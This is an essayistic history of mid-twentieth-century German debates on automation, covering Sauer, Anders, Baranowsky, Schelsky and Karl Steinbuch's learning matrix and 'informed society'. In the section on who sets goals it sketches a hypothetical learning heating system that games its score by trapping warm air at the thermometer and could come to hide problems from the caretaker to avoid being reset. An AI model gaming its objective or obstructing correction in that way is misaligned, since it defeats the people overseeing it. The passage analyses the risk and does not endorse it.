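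Sauer described a computer as a machine that carries out a sequence of elementary operations according to a program, without anyone intervening between the steps. The Munich computer PERM managed about 7,000 operations a second, and the American STRETCH, probably the fastest machine at the time, about 300,000. Sauer put the theoretical limit for machines of the size then expected at around a billion operations a second, because no signal can travel faster than light. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a machine whose signals have to travel that far for each operation cannot exceed that rate. Engineers later passed this limit by making the parts far smaller.

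Sauer then explains that computers can solve every problem for which there is an algorithm, a rule that leads to the solution in a finite number of steps. To make this precise, he uses the Turing machine, an imaginary computer devised by the English mathematician Alan Turing, with extremely simple instructions and unlimited memory. A class of problems is algorithmically solvable if a Turing machine can solve it. Numbers can stand for words, moves in a game or logical formulas, so these problems include much more than arithmetic. Sauer mentions translation, proofs in geometry and chess, although the chess programs of the day looked only a few moves ahead and could at best match mediocre players.

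The limit Sauer states most firmly follows from the same definition. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm exists for certain problems. His example is the decision problem in certain systems of logic, the problem of finding a general procedure that determines whether any given formula is provable. No computer will ever have such a procedure. But this separates people from machines only if people can do what no algorithm can. A logician who proves one difficult formula has not found a general procedure, and a computer may prove the same formula. Sauer does not claim that people are exempt from the limit, and he says nobody can yet tell how far a computer might go in simulating mental activities.

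Sauer makes a bolder claim about language. He repeats the joke about a computer that translated "out of sight, out of mind" into another language and back again, and produced "invisible idiot". Machine translation must always fail, he says, when the essential things stand between the lines, as in a modern poem, and this is a genuine limit for any machine. He gives no proof, and his next example weakens his claim. Turing had proposed to test a machine's intelligence by letting someone question it from another room and guess whether it was human. To show that such tests are absurd, Sauer borrows a dialogue from his colleague Hubert Cremer. The questioner asks who wrote the line about the land where the lemons bloom, and the answer is Goethe. The questioner then asks whether it could be oranges, and is told that this would spoil the metre. Asked whether it could be cannons, a machine might answer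 no, because cannons do not bloom, or yes, if its store of literature included the poem by Erich Kästner in which they do. Kästner's line is a bitter parody of Goethe's and depends on what it leaves unsaid. A machine that can bring it up at the right moment has come at least some way towards reading between the lines. Today's language models translate the proverb correctly and can often explain a parody, so the limit was one of the machines and methods Sauer knew.

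Sauer concludes that program-controlled automata will only ever be able to do what people have instructed them to do. They will never, he says, be the independent partners of man that appear in macabre visions of robots, because a machine would then have to invent programs and set itself problems. He finds this idea absurd unless one stretches the word "automaton" to include the human brain, in which case he considers the dispute to be only about words.

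If the brain is an automaton, then at least one kind of automaton sets itself problems, and whether people can build another becomes a practical question. The claim about instructions is also ambiguous. A computer does only what its program prescribes, but it can still do things its programmer did not foresee. Sauer himself explains why in the first part of the address. A program can contain conditional jumps, which send the machine to a different place in the program if some intermediate result is not positive. Because the machine arrives at these results only while it is running, nobody can foresee which course it will take. The draughts program that Wiener had described in *Science* the year before beat its programmer, although it was program-controlled in exactly Sauer's sense.

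Sauer concluded that people had a duty to make sure automata made life more worthy of human beings and not less free, and that no automaton could relieve them of this responsibility. Karl Steinbuch, whose *Automat und Mensch* came out in the same year, was much less willing to accept limits set in advance on what machines could do. But Sauer's last point does not depend on those limits, because people would be responsible for what they handed over to machines even if machines could do everything.

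### Anders and the general's computer

Günther Anders, in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), thought people were already giving this responsibility away. Anders belongs only partly to the West German debate. He was born in Breslau, fled the Nazis and settled in Vienna in 1950 (Morat 2006), and Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, calls him an Austrian philosopher. But a Munich publisher brought out the book, and West German writers on automation knew it.

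Günther Anders's *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* consists of three long studies, on machines, on radio and television, and on the atomic bomb, and a shorter piece on Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*. In Morat's summary, the book argues that people can no longer keep pace with their own products or match their perfection. Anders calls the resulting feeling "Promethean shame". Prometheus might have been proud of stealing fire for mankind, but modern man is ashamed before the electronic brain he has built because it can do so much more than he can.

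Anders also describes a gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine. With the bomb, for example, a man can press a button that kills 100,000 people, but he cannot picture 100,000 deaths or feel anything in proportion to them. Anders finds the same gap in a story about the Korean War, which Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* retells. In the story, General Douglas MacArthur, a hero of the Second World War, lost the power to make his own strategic decisions in Korea, and they were handed to an "electronic brain". The machine was supposed to calculate with all the data, but Anders stresses that this meant only the data that anyone could feed into it.

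Anders's story may not be accurate history. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after the general had publicly opposed his policy, and the two men's quarrel was over who was in command. The claim that a computer then settled the strategy is Anders's.

Anders's argument holds even if the event never happened. A staff officer can enter the number of divisions, the tonnage of supplies and the expected losses, but not what it means to burn down a village, so the computer's answer will leave that out even if the computer makes no mistakes. Günther's case for trusting a machine that neither lies nor contradicts itself therefore fails, because Anders's machine could meet both conditions and still omit whatever nobody had been able to express as a number.

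In the story, people give the decision to the computer because they think it calculates better than they do. The computer has no desires and does not seize control. People could take the decision back at any time if they still trusted themselves to make it. Promethean shame helps to explain why they might not, since someone ashamed of his own fallibility is unlikely to overrule the machine that makes him feel fallible.

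Anders blamed people for this more than machines. He dedicated the book to his father, the psychologist William Stern, who had spent his life distinguishing persons from things and whom the Nazis drove out of Germany. According to the dedication, Stern's kindness and the optimism of his age had long kept him from seeing that the way people actually treat one another, rather than the way scientists study them, turns a person into a thing.

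The book had no English edition for decades. The American magazine *Against the Current* (2026) called Christopher John Müller's recent translation of the first volume superb and welcomed it as a chance for Anders to reach a much wider audience.

### The radar computer

By the early 1960s the idea that machines were making decisions had reached ordinary political readers. In October 1963 the supplement to the weekly *Das Parlament* printed three chapters by the American economist Walter Buckingham. *Automation* (Buckingham 1963) distinguishes older machines, which only did physical work, from electronic ones, which decide and control. Günther had made much the same distinction between his classical and trans-classical machines. Buckingham adds that his own society, despite its wealth, had become almost completely dependent on machines.

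At about the same time, in the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*, Baranowsky asked directly whether man might lose his rule over the robot. He based the question on the word "cybernetics", which comes from the Greek for a steersman, though he thought a ship's pilot was the better comparison. A helmsman turns the wheel as he is told, whereas a pilot accepts the captain's commission to bring the ship into port and then chooses the course himself. Baranowsky argued that a computer that learns and has to find its own way to a solution has the same kind of discretion, and that the more it has, the freer it becomes of its program.

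Discretion does not imply freedom. A computer that chooses between two methods is still carrying out its program, just as a ship's pilot who chooses between two channels is still carrying out the commission. For control, it matters more whether anyone can check the choice before it causes damage.

Baranowsky's best example is American air surveillance, which he reports is now steered entirely by an electronic brain. It examines radar reports of supposed attackers, weighs the military risk, puts the nuclear defences on alert if necessary and informs the president. The president still makes the formal decision, but Baranowsky argues that the actual decision about war and peace, and about the lives of millions, has passed to a machine without a conscience. He finds this more disastrous than if the formal decision had passed to it. He may well exaggerate what the computers of the day did, but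 his distinction between the formal and the actual decision holds, because a president with only a few minutes, no information except what the computer gives him and forces already on alert may decide very little even if he signs the order himself.

Baranowsky also quotes Wiener's remark about the clever and obedient slave, and reports his fear that mankind might end up like the sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot think of the word that stops the broom. He sets out the danger clearly, but the reassurance he then offers is misplaced. He argues that the machine lacks self-consciousness, so it can feel no obligation and form no values. In his view, this incurable lack of character means that it will remain a slave even if it has the creative powers of an Einstein. He thinks robots could seize power only if people lost their sense of good and evil.

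Baranowsky makes the common assumption that a machine must be conscious to take control, but his own example of the radar computer contradicts it. That machine has no self-consciousness, values or wish to rule, yet by his account it already makes the actual decision about war. Nor do people have to lose their sense of good and evil for this to happen. A decent president with four minutes to respond to a false alarm is in the same position as a wicked one. Baranowsky is more convincing when he calls the arrangement a sign of human unscrupulousness, since people set it up and could have built in more time.

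His other defence of man is imagination. He argues that a computer may find a new way to solve a problem, but will never, in the middle of an astronomical calculation, think of marking the second movement of a violin sonata allegretto instead of allegro. That may be true, but an air defence computer doesn't need to have such ideas. Baranowsky also has trouble saying what man's advantage is. He first writes that heredity, upbringing and circumstances leave people with zero freedom, like the thinking machine, but then bases man's rule over the machine on man having more freedom.

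### A giant brain in Arizona

German-speaking novelists also wrote about military computers. Heinrich Hauser, a German writer who had emigrated to the United States, published *The Brain* under the name Alexander Blade in the American magazine *Amazing Stories* in October 1948. In the novel, the entomologist Dr. Semper Lee is unexpectedly summoned to Cephalon, a new city in Arizona that houses an enormous mechanical brain. The machine may be more powerful than the atomic bomb, and Lee begins to wonder what the military intends to do with it. This early worry about the machine's owners is closer to Anders's general than to a robot revolt. Hauser also compares the computer with the bomb, as Bense did.

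The American fiction that Günther brought to German readers went further. In Williamson's and Asimov's books, machines rule people for their own good, an idea that Günther defended in one case and treated with amusement in the other. His commentary on Williamson describes the mechanical brain as a kind of prosthesis that people will need for tasks in space travel that exceed their physical limits. The comparison is reassuring, but people do not control Williamson's robots as they would an artificial leg.

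### Schelsky and the technical state

The sociologist Helmut Schelsky described a loss of control that did not require a giant brain. In 1957 he had been optimistic, expecting automation to humanise industrial work by freeing workers from the rhythm of the machine. His lecture *Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation* ("Man in Scientific Civilisation", 1961) is about government and is much less optimistic. Schelsky argues that in a state built on science and technology, technical necessity increasingly replaces political choice. Politicians rely on experts, and where the experts can determine the best solution, there is nothing left for politicians to decide or for voters to change, so parliaments and elections continue but lose their substance.

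In Schelsky's account, people lose control through the ordinary work of administration. No one seizes power or needs to admire a machine. A ministry that needs electricity needs a grid, and the grid requires standards, forecasts and a planning office. There are good reasons for each step, but no one can say when anybody chose the result. Schelsky's citizens would find it hard to say what they should ask for, unlike Anders's general, who could name the decision he had lost and might demand it back.

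The argument depends on the assumption that experts can find the best solution without first deciding what it should be best for. Engineers can work out which power station produces the cheapest electricity, which is least likely to explode and which emits the least soot. If these are three different power stations, no calculation will tell the minister which to build. He has to decide how much money a lower risk is worth, and voters can disagree with him. Wiener's bottle factory owner made the same kind of choice, knowingly or not, when he set his plant to maximum output. Schelsky therefore describes less a necessity than a habit of treating the goal as given, which an administration can keep up for a very long time.

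## Karl Steinbuch's "Automat und Mensch", 1961

In the year of Schelsky's lecture, Karl Steinbuch published *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Man"), a bestseller that compared human and machine intelligence (Steinbuch, 1961). He wrote as an engineer who could point to a machine of his own. When Sauer told the Bavarian Academy that December that the idea of a machine inventing its own programs was absurd, Steinbuch had already spent more than two years on a circuit meant to do something similar.

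### The learning matrix

In the 1950s a programmer had to write out every step a computer would take. In a lecture at Karlsruhe in June 1959, which Aumann quotes, Steinbuch said that this had become routine for numerical work, but that for some other tasks nobody had even a working hypothesis. His examples were finding new mathematical laws and combining words into a meaningful and grammatical translation. He wanted automata that changed their behaviour with experience and found the necessary steps themselves. The learning matrix was his first attempt to build one.

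Steinbuch took the idea for the learning matrix from the conditioned reflex. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had given dogs a signal, such as the ticking of a metronome, each time he fed them, and after enough repetitions the signal alone made them salivate. The learning matrix forms connections of this kind electrically. In simplified form, it is a grid in which each vertical wire stands for a feature, each horizontal wire stands for a meaning, and each crossing is a connection whose strength can change.

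The matrix works in two phases. In the learning phase, an operator simultaneously puts signals on the wires for an object's features and the wire for its meaning, which slightly strengthens the connection wherever two live wires cross. In the second phase, which Steinbuch called the *Kannphase* ("can phase") because the machine can now do the task, the operator enters only the features. Each meaning wire adds up the strengths of its connections to the live feature wires, and the circuit selects the wire with the highest total.

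Suppose the matrix has to tell the letter P from the letter L by three features: a closed loop, an upright stroke and a bar at the foot. The operator shows it ten Ps and ten Ls from a bad printing press. Nine of the Ps have a visible loop, all ten have the stroke, and one has a smudge at the bottom that passes for a bar. None of the Ls has a loop, all have the stroke, and eight have a visible bar. If each joint signal adds one unit, the six connections end up like this:

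| | Loop | Upright stroke | Bar at foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| L | 0 | 10 | 8 |

A clean new P has a loop and a stroke, so the P wire gets 9 + 10 = 19 and the L wire gets 10. If the new P has a smudge at the foot, all three feature wires are live, and the P wire still gets more than the L wire, 20 to 18. If an L is so faint that only its bar shows, the L wire gets 8 and the P wire gets 1. Nobody has written a rule for any of these cases. The circuit also works in reverse, so a signal on the P wire comes out most strongly on the stroke and loop wires.

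The matrix can choose only among meanings it has learned. It classifies an O, which has only a loop, as a P. An I gives ten units each to L and P, so the matrix cannot distinguish between them. Teaching it I as a third meaning does not help by itself, because the stroke then gives ten units to all three letters. Adding a second wire for each feature, which carries a signal when that feature is absent, solves the problem. After ten clean Is in the learning phase, a new I scores 30 on its own wire, 22 on the wire for L and 20 on the wire for P.

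An engineer still has to do the harder part of reading, which is to choose the features and build a device that can detect a loop in a blotted letter. In *Zeichenerkennung*, the book's chapter on character recognition, Steinbuch wrote that in no other field were artificial systems so obviously inferior to organic ones as in seeing. He was disagreeing with a famous physicist, quoted at the start of the chapter, who is supposed to have said that he would dismiss any optician who supplied an instrument as imperfect as the human eye. At a German colloquium on character recognition in 1972, researchers could report usable methods for typescript but still none for handwriting.

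Steinbuch hoped that the matrix would read characters, recognise speech, decode damaged signals and retrieve stored information. In an August 1960 letter to a director of Standard Elektrik Lorenz, his former employer, he called it "a magic wand for learning processes" but admitted that he could hardly name an immediate use for it. The firm wanted patents and a product it could mass-produce, and in November 1961 it told him that it could no longer support the project effectively. It still helped him obtain a patent in 1965, but no other company would pay to develop the circuit, and by about 1970 his own institute had given up trying to build it for practical use. A general-purpose computer could simulate learning in a program, which made special wiring unnecessary.

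The research that had begun with the matrix continued, and the defence ministry's research programme paid for almost all the institute's work on character recognition and adaptive systems. From 1966 the group concentrated on the automatic evaluation of aerial photographs.

### Automata that improve on their designers

A matrix that sorts letters reacts to what it is shown, but in the 1959 lecture Steinbuch had already described a more ambitious automaton that would contain an internal model of the outside world. Before acting, it would try out several possible actions in the model, predict how the world would probably react to each, and carry out only the one that produced the desired reaction. An automatic crane of this kind could work out beforehand which ways of swinging a load would hit a wall.

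Steinbuch thought the main obstacle for learning automata was memory. The computers of the time could store too little to represent a complicated environment, so learning automata would be useful only where a fairly simple model was enough. He regarded the brain's enormous storage capacity as its greatest advantage over the computer, but he expected this advantage to be temporary because computer memories were growing fast. He said learning systems would become very important in many fields in the coming decades.

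By 1963 Steinbuch had combined learning matrices into what he called an autonomous learning matrix dipole. It was supposed to adapt to its surroundings according to a scale of values that someone had given it. A system with more than one matrix could contain an internal model that changed with experience.

Steinbuch made his strongest claims in a 1962 article. He distinguished learning by imitation, in which the automaton learns to do what its teacher does, from independent and creative learning, in which it improves on everything its teachers know. He compared the second kind to the mutation and selection through which species acquired their mental abilities. The automaton varies its program and keeps the variations that work better. He wrote that it will develop ways of functioning this way that its designer never thought of.

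The article appeared in a journal of the Association of German Engineers, where engineers had assured readers a few years earlier that creative work would be left to humans. Steinbuch's claim also goes against Sauer's view of program-controlled automata, and it extends Wiener's point about the draughts program to programs in general. His evidence was weaker than Wiener's because the draughts program existed, while the automaton that would surpass all known functions was a prediction.

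### Mind without anything beyond physics

*Automat und Mensch* was controversial for its thesis about the mind. Steinbuch argued that when we observe mental functions, we observe the intake, processing, storage and output of information. He held that it was neither proved nor likely that explaining these functions required assumptions beyond physics. He thought people could analyse thinking as rationally as they analysed metabolism or the movement of muscles.

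Steinbuch summed up his position in what he called the thesis of cybernetics, that the arrangement of an organism's parts and their physical effects on each other can in principle completely explain its life and mental processes. As evidence he cited machines that already performed functions that had until recently seemed unique to living things, and especially to people. He saw no obstacle in principle to building a technical system as large and complex as the human nervous system, and considered it a question of effort.

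The machines of the early 1960s gave this thesis some support, since each mental task a machine took over was one fewer for which anyone needed to assume a special power of mind. But these successes did not show that machines would eventually perform every mental task. A person could accept everything Steinbuch said about calculators and learning circuits and still think that machines could never perform some function, perhaps the understanding of a poem. His case is stronger as an argument about the burden of proof. If physics has explained digestion and reflexes and is beginning to explain pattern recognition, then someone who thinks it must fail at a certain point ought to say where and why. Günther had tried to do this with his metalanguage argument, but that argument does not apply to Steinbuch's learning automata, whose designer does not describe their thinking in advance.

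Steinbuch's treatment of consciousness is less convincing. He wrote that every subjective experience corresponds to a situation of the organism that physics can describe. In Aumann's reading, he particularly wanted to overcome psychophysical parallelism, the doctrine that mental and bodily events occur together without either causing the other. But a parallelist could accept Steinbuch's sentence, because parallelism also holds that a bodily event accompanies every experience. To refute parallelism, Steinbuch needs his larger claim that the bodily event also explains the experience, which the correspondence does not establish.

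The sentence also leaves open whether machines can be conscious. If it is true, every experience in an organism comes with a physical state, but a similar state made of wires and magnets might still come with no experience. Someone could be as strict about physics as Steinbuch was and hold that pain depends on the chemistry of nerve cells, as digestion depends on the chemistry of the stomach.

Steinbuch also used the learning matrix to help explain consciousness. In the example of the printed letters, three features that can each be present or absent give eight possible patterns, which the circuit reduces to one of two meanings. If the eight patterns are equally likely and so are the two meanings, three bits go in and one comes out. Steinbuch thought that the human senses likewise compress information, that it must expand again to control the muscles, and that consciousness lies in between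 and handles only what the nervous system has already condensed. This is a reasonable account of why people notice a face and not a million points of light. But the matrix also condenses information, and nobody supposed that it was aware of the letters, so compression does not explain why people are aware of the face.

Steinbuch also offered the matrix as a model of meaning, which Shannon's theory of information had left out. His collaborator Helmar Frank agreed that psychologists and students of language could use it to formulate their problems more clearly. But the horizontal wire in the example means P only because the operator used it for Ps. Relabelling it "duck" would have changed nothing in the circuit. The more ambitious automaton, with its internal model, is a better candidate for a model of meaning, because its internal states guide its actions, and wrongly representing a wall has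 consequences for the crane.

### From machine intelligence to a theory of man

*Automat und Mensch* changed a good deal over ten years. The 1961 edition had 253 pages and the subtitle "On Human and Machine Intelligence". Steinbuch (1963) enlarged the book to 392 pages and changed the subtitle to "Cybernetic Facts and Hypotheses". Steinbuch (1965) revised and enlarged it again but kept the subtitle. The fourth edition (1971) is a revised paperback of 266 pages, subtitled "On the Way to a Cybernetic Anthropology".

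The 1963 subtitle at least makes clear that the book contains guesses as well as facts. The 1971 subtitle introduces a theory of man, and the first chapter is now "Cybernetic Anthropology". Chapters on learning automata and the learning matrix remain, alongside others on consciousness, automata and people in space, and a hypothetical cognitive system. The final chapters cover organisation and the press, subjects closer to the "informed society" about which Steinbuch had meanwhile written another book.

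Aumann finds it paradoxical that the anthropology grew out of the research rather than guiding it. The timing is also odd. By 1971 Steinbuch claimed only that his circuit, the learning matrix, had been one of the earliest to treat organic and technical information processing as functionally equal, yet the theory of man for which it had served as a model had moved to the front of the book. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because the thesis that minds are physical does not depend on any one circuit and could be true even though the learning matrix failed. But the failure should have made Steinbuch more careful about presenting the circuit as evidence.

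The differences between editions also make Steinbuch's views harder to date. Aumann quotes the book without distinguishing between editions, and one of his quotations, which says that brains and computers have very little in common, comes from page 258, which the first edition does not have. The statements of the physicalist thesis come from the opening pages and could be from any edition. It is safe to say that Steinbuch held the thesis during the 1960s, but these words may not have appeared in the 1961 edition.

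### Would automata surpass people?

Steinbuch addressed the question of superiority by judging particular abilities, and none of his judgements amounts to a claim that machines were superior in general. He considered the machines of 1961 far behind humans in seeing and behind, for the time being, in storage. He expected machines to go beyond their designers' knowledge in creative learning.

By 1965 Steinbuch had compared people with machines for space flight and judged human astronauts poorly suited to it. People tolerate only small amounts of acceleration and radiation and small changes of temperature. They have to breathe, eat and excrete, weightlessness affects their muscles and circulation, and they may break down mentally. Their senses respond to narrow ranges of sound and light, while instruments can detect far more. Engineers still planned to send people because automata could not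 yet perform many of the intelligent functions a flight required.

Steinbuch expected technical systems to master most of the functions essential for space flight within some decades. He thought the difficulty lay less in higher thought than in doing relatively simple things reliably at the right moment, and above all in recognising a pattern whatever its position or size, even when it was twisted. The systems would need a "technical perceptor" that could recognise patterns automatically, and electronics that packed far more parts into the same space and corrected their own faults. After that, he expected there to be no technical reason to put a pilot on board.

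This forecast is good by the standards of the period because it includes a specific ability, a rough date and what has to happen first. Spacecraft now dock with a space station without a pilot at the controls. The forecast is also limited, because a machine that lands a capsule better than any pilot replaces the pilot but may be unable to do anything else.

The clearest statement on general superiority that Aumann quotes comes from a 1971 article on machine intelligence and character recognition. Steinbuch wrote that studies of how automata solve problems show what computers can do and prepare people for the day when computers are "possibly 'more intelligent' than humans". He qualified the claim with "possibly" and with the quotation marks around "more intelligent", and he did not say when that day would come or in which abilities computers would lead or lag behind.

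In the same article, Steinbuch conceded that the expectations of the 1950s had not come true and that researchers had become somewhat resigned as they saw how large the task was. He still saw no reason to think that machine intelligence would suddenly run into an insurmountable difficulty, such as a mental function that cybernetics could not explain. He thought that large enough general-purpose computers would be able to solve complicated recognition problems such as diagnosing X-ray images.

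Steinbuch's physicalism gave him a reason to take machine superiority seriously. If the brain is a physical system, then at least one arrangement of matter produces human intelligence, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if no other arrangement could do better. The human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a machine. This argument shows only that superior machines are possible, not that people will ever know enough to build them. Steinbuch was ambivalent about that. He called building a system as complex as the nervous system a matter of effort, but he also wrote that the brain's performance, reliability and efficiency were beyond the engineer's reach and that the engineer could only admire it.

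The two remarks are compatible if Steinbuch meant that engineers could match the brain's abilities but not its efficiency. A computer the size of a warehouse might be more intelligent than any person and still be clumsy compared with a brain. He was more hopeful about the machines than Wiener was, and seems to have been much less worried.

### Who sets the goals

The automata Steinbuch described do not choose their own goals. The one in the 1959 lecture searches for the action that produces the "desired" reaction, presumably the one its designer or owner wants. The 1963 dipole adapts according to a scale of values it has been given. Even the automaton that develops unforeseen ways of functioning needs a standard for which variations are better, and Steinbuch does not describe the machine inventing that standard.

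Aumann draws on the book, on Steinbuch's articles from 1958 to 1971 and on Steinbuch's letters to Standard Elektrik Lorenz. He reports no passage in which Steinbuch discusses automata that set their own goals or resist correction. Aumann was writing the history of a circuit, so his study cannot prove that the book never mentions these subjects. It does show that they were not part of the research programme that produced the book.

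That is a pity, because Steinbuch already had the parts of the problem. Suppose engineers combine them in a learning system that heats a building. They give it a scale of values on which it scores well whenever the thermometer in the hall reads 20 degrees, and they let it vary its program and keep whatever scores better. One variation closes a ventilation flap, so that warm air collects around the thermometer while the offices stay cold. The system scores better, so it keeps the variation. Somebody had to put a candle under the thermometer to fool the simple thermostat in the first section, but a learning system can discover an equivalent trick by itself, even if nobody foresaw it. Steinbuch himself argued that automata would find things nobody had foreseen.

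The internal model adds a further difficulty if it includes the caretaker. If he resets the system whenever the offices get cold, an action that keeps him from noticing will have a better predicted score than one that does not. A machine could therefore come to obstruct correction without wishing to survive or having chosen a goal of its own. In 1959 this was a remote possibility because no computer had enough memory for a model that included caretakers, but Steinbuch said the shortage was temporary.

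Wiener's 1960 warning about wrongly chosen purposes applies to the "given scale of values" in Steinbuch's design. Judging by the passages Aumann quotes, Steinbuch treated the scale as another technical parameter for the engineer to supply.

### Circular reasoning and other objections

The book quickly found readers abroad, and the British *Mathematical Gazette* reviewed it in 1962. In West Germany it drew both praise and attack. The most damaging objection to cybernetic accounts of the mind came from the American information scientist Mortimer Taube, whose critique appeared in German in 1966 as *Der Mythos der Denkmaschine* ("The Myth of the Thinking Machine"). He argued that researchers who wanted to prove an analogy between man and machine were reasoning in a circle, because they "discovered" what they had already assumed.

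Aumann applies the charge of circular reasoning to Steinbuch. An engineer builds a circuit based on his idea of how the brain learns. When the circuit learns to some degree, he concludes that the brain works like the circuit, although he designed that resemblance into it. The circularity might not have mattered if the original idea had come from careful physiology, but Steinbuch had never studied the subject closely. The biologist Bernhard Hassenstein granted that the learning matrix contained a new idea but denied that it could model memory or intelligence. The computer pioneer Friedrich L. Bauer called it utter humbug and crudely mechanistic. Both men made these comments in interviews with Aumann after Steinbuch's death in June 2005.

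Steinbuch wrote on page 258 that brains and computers differ in substance, structure and the essential ways they function, and that they resemble each other only in producing achievements that people call mental. Frank had made a similar point about the matrix in 1961. He and Steinbuch aimed to replace people in certain mental tasks by the simplest technical means, not to imitate organisms as exactly as possible.

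If a learning circuit and a brain have only their results in common, as Steinbuch replies, then Hassenstein's complaint about physiology does not count against the circuit as a piece of engineering. But then the circuit cannot show how people think either, and Steinbuch can no longer use its resemblance to the brain, as he does in another chapter, as his main evidence that human thinking is nothing more than information processing.

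Taube's objection undermines the inference from machines to people, but it leaves open how far machines can go. It therefore matters much less to the question of superiority than his readers may have supposed. A machine that solves problems by methods quite unlike ours could still solve more of them, just as a crane is stronger than any arm even though it lifts differently.

Other critics felt that the thesis degraded man. Steinbuch replied that it implied no contempt for people, and that an engineer who knew how hard it was to build even simple artificial systems had more reason than anyone to admire the brain. This is fair, but it probably did not satisfy those who based human dignity on a soul or on freedom of the will, because they wanted more than admiration for a very good machine. A better answer is that a person who suffers and has plans deserves respect whatever he is made of, and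 that his suffering and plans are real even if physics can explain them.

Both large churches took up the general subject by the end of the decade. Büchel's *Mensch und Automat* (1969) surveyed the literature on cybernetics for the Catholic monthly *Stimmen der Zeit*. Beck's *Der Mensch und die Denkmaschine* (1970), subtitled "Cybernetics Challenges Us", was a booklet for a Protestant centre that studied world views. Steinbuch's thesis leaves an immaterial soul nothing to explain, so Christians who believe in such a soul have a direct reason to reject it, but they have no comparable reason to deny that a machine might one day outperform people at intellectual work.

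The Viennese computer pioneer Heinz Zemanek, who knew Steinbuch's work well, thought the response to *Automat und Mensch*, both favourable and hostile, had given its author a mission. Steinbuch wanted to show his readers that they contradicted themselves by rejecting the technology they used to make their lives comfortable. He blamed scholars in the humanities, the media and a broad educated class that counted almost anything as culture but thought it normal to know nothing of mathematics, physics or engineering.

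## Steinbuch's informed society and his turn to politics, 1966–1980

In 1966 Steinbuch published *Die informierte Gesellschaft* ("The Informed Society"), a history of communications technology with forecasts about its future. It quickly became a bestseller, and by the time of Rowohlt's 1969 paperback the print run had reached its 31st to 40th thousand. Steinbuch had compared machines with people in *Automat und Mensch*, but now he wrote about a society that would depend on machines for its information, and he became more interested in who would steer it.

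### What "informed" meant

Steinbuch wrote that information is the beginning and foundation of society. In *Informierte Welt* (1974), the media scholar Michael Schmolke remarked that this sounds commonplace, and it is true even of a village whose elders meet under a tree. In the 1960s, however, machines were storing and transmitting a growing share of the information and beginning to combine it. Steinbuch's informed society is one that relies on this technical processing.

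Members of an informed society do not necessarily know more, although the word "informed" also suggests that they will. If a tax office can retrieve anyone's income in seconds, the state is better informed, but taxpayers know no more than before. Schmolke, deliberately exaggerating somewhat, summed up the mood of those years as the belief that progress is faster when more information is available. He recalled that many politicians and young researchers took Steinbuch's book as the programme of a new Enlightenment inspired by cybernetics.

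Steinbuch thought mankind was passing from an irrational age to a rational, scientific one, and he gave four reasons. Psychoanalysis had shown that the unconscious can be analysed rationally, and cybernetics had shown that the mind can be explained without assumptions beyond physics. Modern transport and communications were confronting cultures with one another. Nuclear weapons made it politically necessary to dismantle ideologies and replace them with a new ethics free of ideology.

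These reasons do not support so large a conclusion. Psychoanalysis and cybernetics may show that scientists can study irrationality, but understanding it is not enough to cure it, just as a doctor can understand addiction without being able to cure a patient. Nuclear weapons give people a strong reason to become more rational, but people may still fail to do so.

### The forecasts

Most of Steinbuch's forecasts extrapolated trends in computing, according to the historian Elke Seefried's study of futures research, *Zukünfte* (2015). He expected computers to keep getting faster and to store more. "Information banks" would gather data from large stores and statistical offices. Governments and authorities would be the main users, but citizens could also consult the banks over the telephone network, and the banks would replace encyclopaedias. "Teaching automata" would divide a subject into small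 steps, send them over telephone lines and test the pupil with multiple-choice questions. In elementary schools they would partly replace the teacher.

Steinbuch attached no exact year to any of these forecasts, so they can be dated only by when he made them:

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer memory will go on growing exponentially | Mid-1960s | Broadly correct for decades |
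| Within a few decades, almost every industrial product will contain computers | 1966 | Largely correct; cars, washing machines and telephones now contain them |
| Information banks reached by telephone will replace encyclopaedias | 1966 | Largely correct; in the 1990s people dialled into the internet over telephone lines, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* ended its print edition in 2012 |
| Teaching automata will partly replace elementary school teachers | 1960s | Mostly wrong; pupils practise with programs, but teachers still run the classes |
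| Mankind will enter a rational age without ideologies | 1966 | Wrong so far; by 1968 many West German students were reading Marx |

Steinbuch's technical forecasts appear more accurate than those of his contemporaries. Ulrich (1980) estimated that about 30 per cent of technology forecasts had come true, with 25 per cent for computing and 15 per cent for automation. But the comparison favours Steinbuch, because his forecasts had no deadline and so had longer to come true. In 1980 Ulrich would probably have had to count Steinbuch's forecast of information banks for citizens as a failure.

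Not everyone at the time expected ordinary people to have access to such banks. *2000 Revisited* (Dobroć and Rothenhäusler, 2020) describes a West German television film from 1972 about a day in the year 2000. In the film, Herr B. works at a data bank that uses punched cards and sells scientific findings to universities, hospitals and politicians. He receives his newspaper by fax and has no computer at home. Steinbuch imagined citizens who could question the bank themselves, which was closer to how people lived in 2000.

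His forecast also raises the problem of dependence on a single source. If one encyclopaedia gives the wrong date for a treaty, a reader can check another. If an information bank has replaced them all, both the reader and a ministry that uses the bank to plan hospitals may have nothing to check it against.

### People and computers deciding together

Steinbuch wanted computers to help with decisions as well as store facts. He thought a learning automaton could keep the results of its earlier runs and calculate the consequences of a decision repeatedly. A city choosing between a bridge and a second ferry, for example, could have the computer simulate twenty years of traffic for each. In his view, research on the future needed inventive people, experts who criticised one another and large computers that connected the facts. According to Seefried, he considered the computers' contribution decisive.

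In *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed", 1968), Steinbuch proposed a "cybernetic state" that would rationalise its functions to the highest perfection but use them only to achieve conscious human goals. In *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft?*, a favourable review in a trade-union journal that year, Heyder reports Steinbuch's view that man is the *kybernetes*, or steersman, of politics, who sets the standards and should not be deterred by supposed practical constraints. Steinbuch meant this role for people to distinguish his state from Schelsky's, in which technical necessity replaces political choice.

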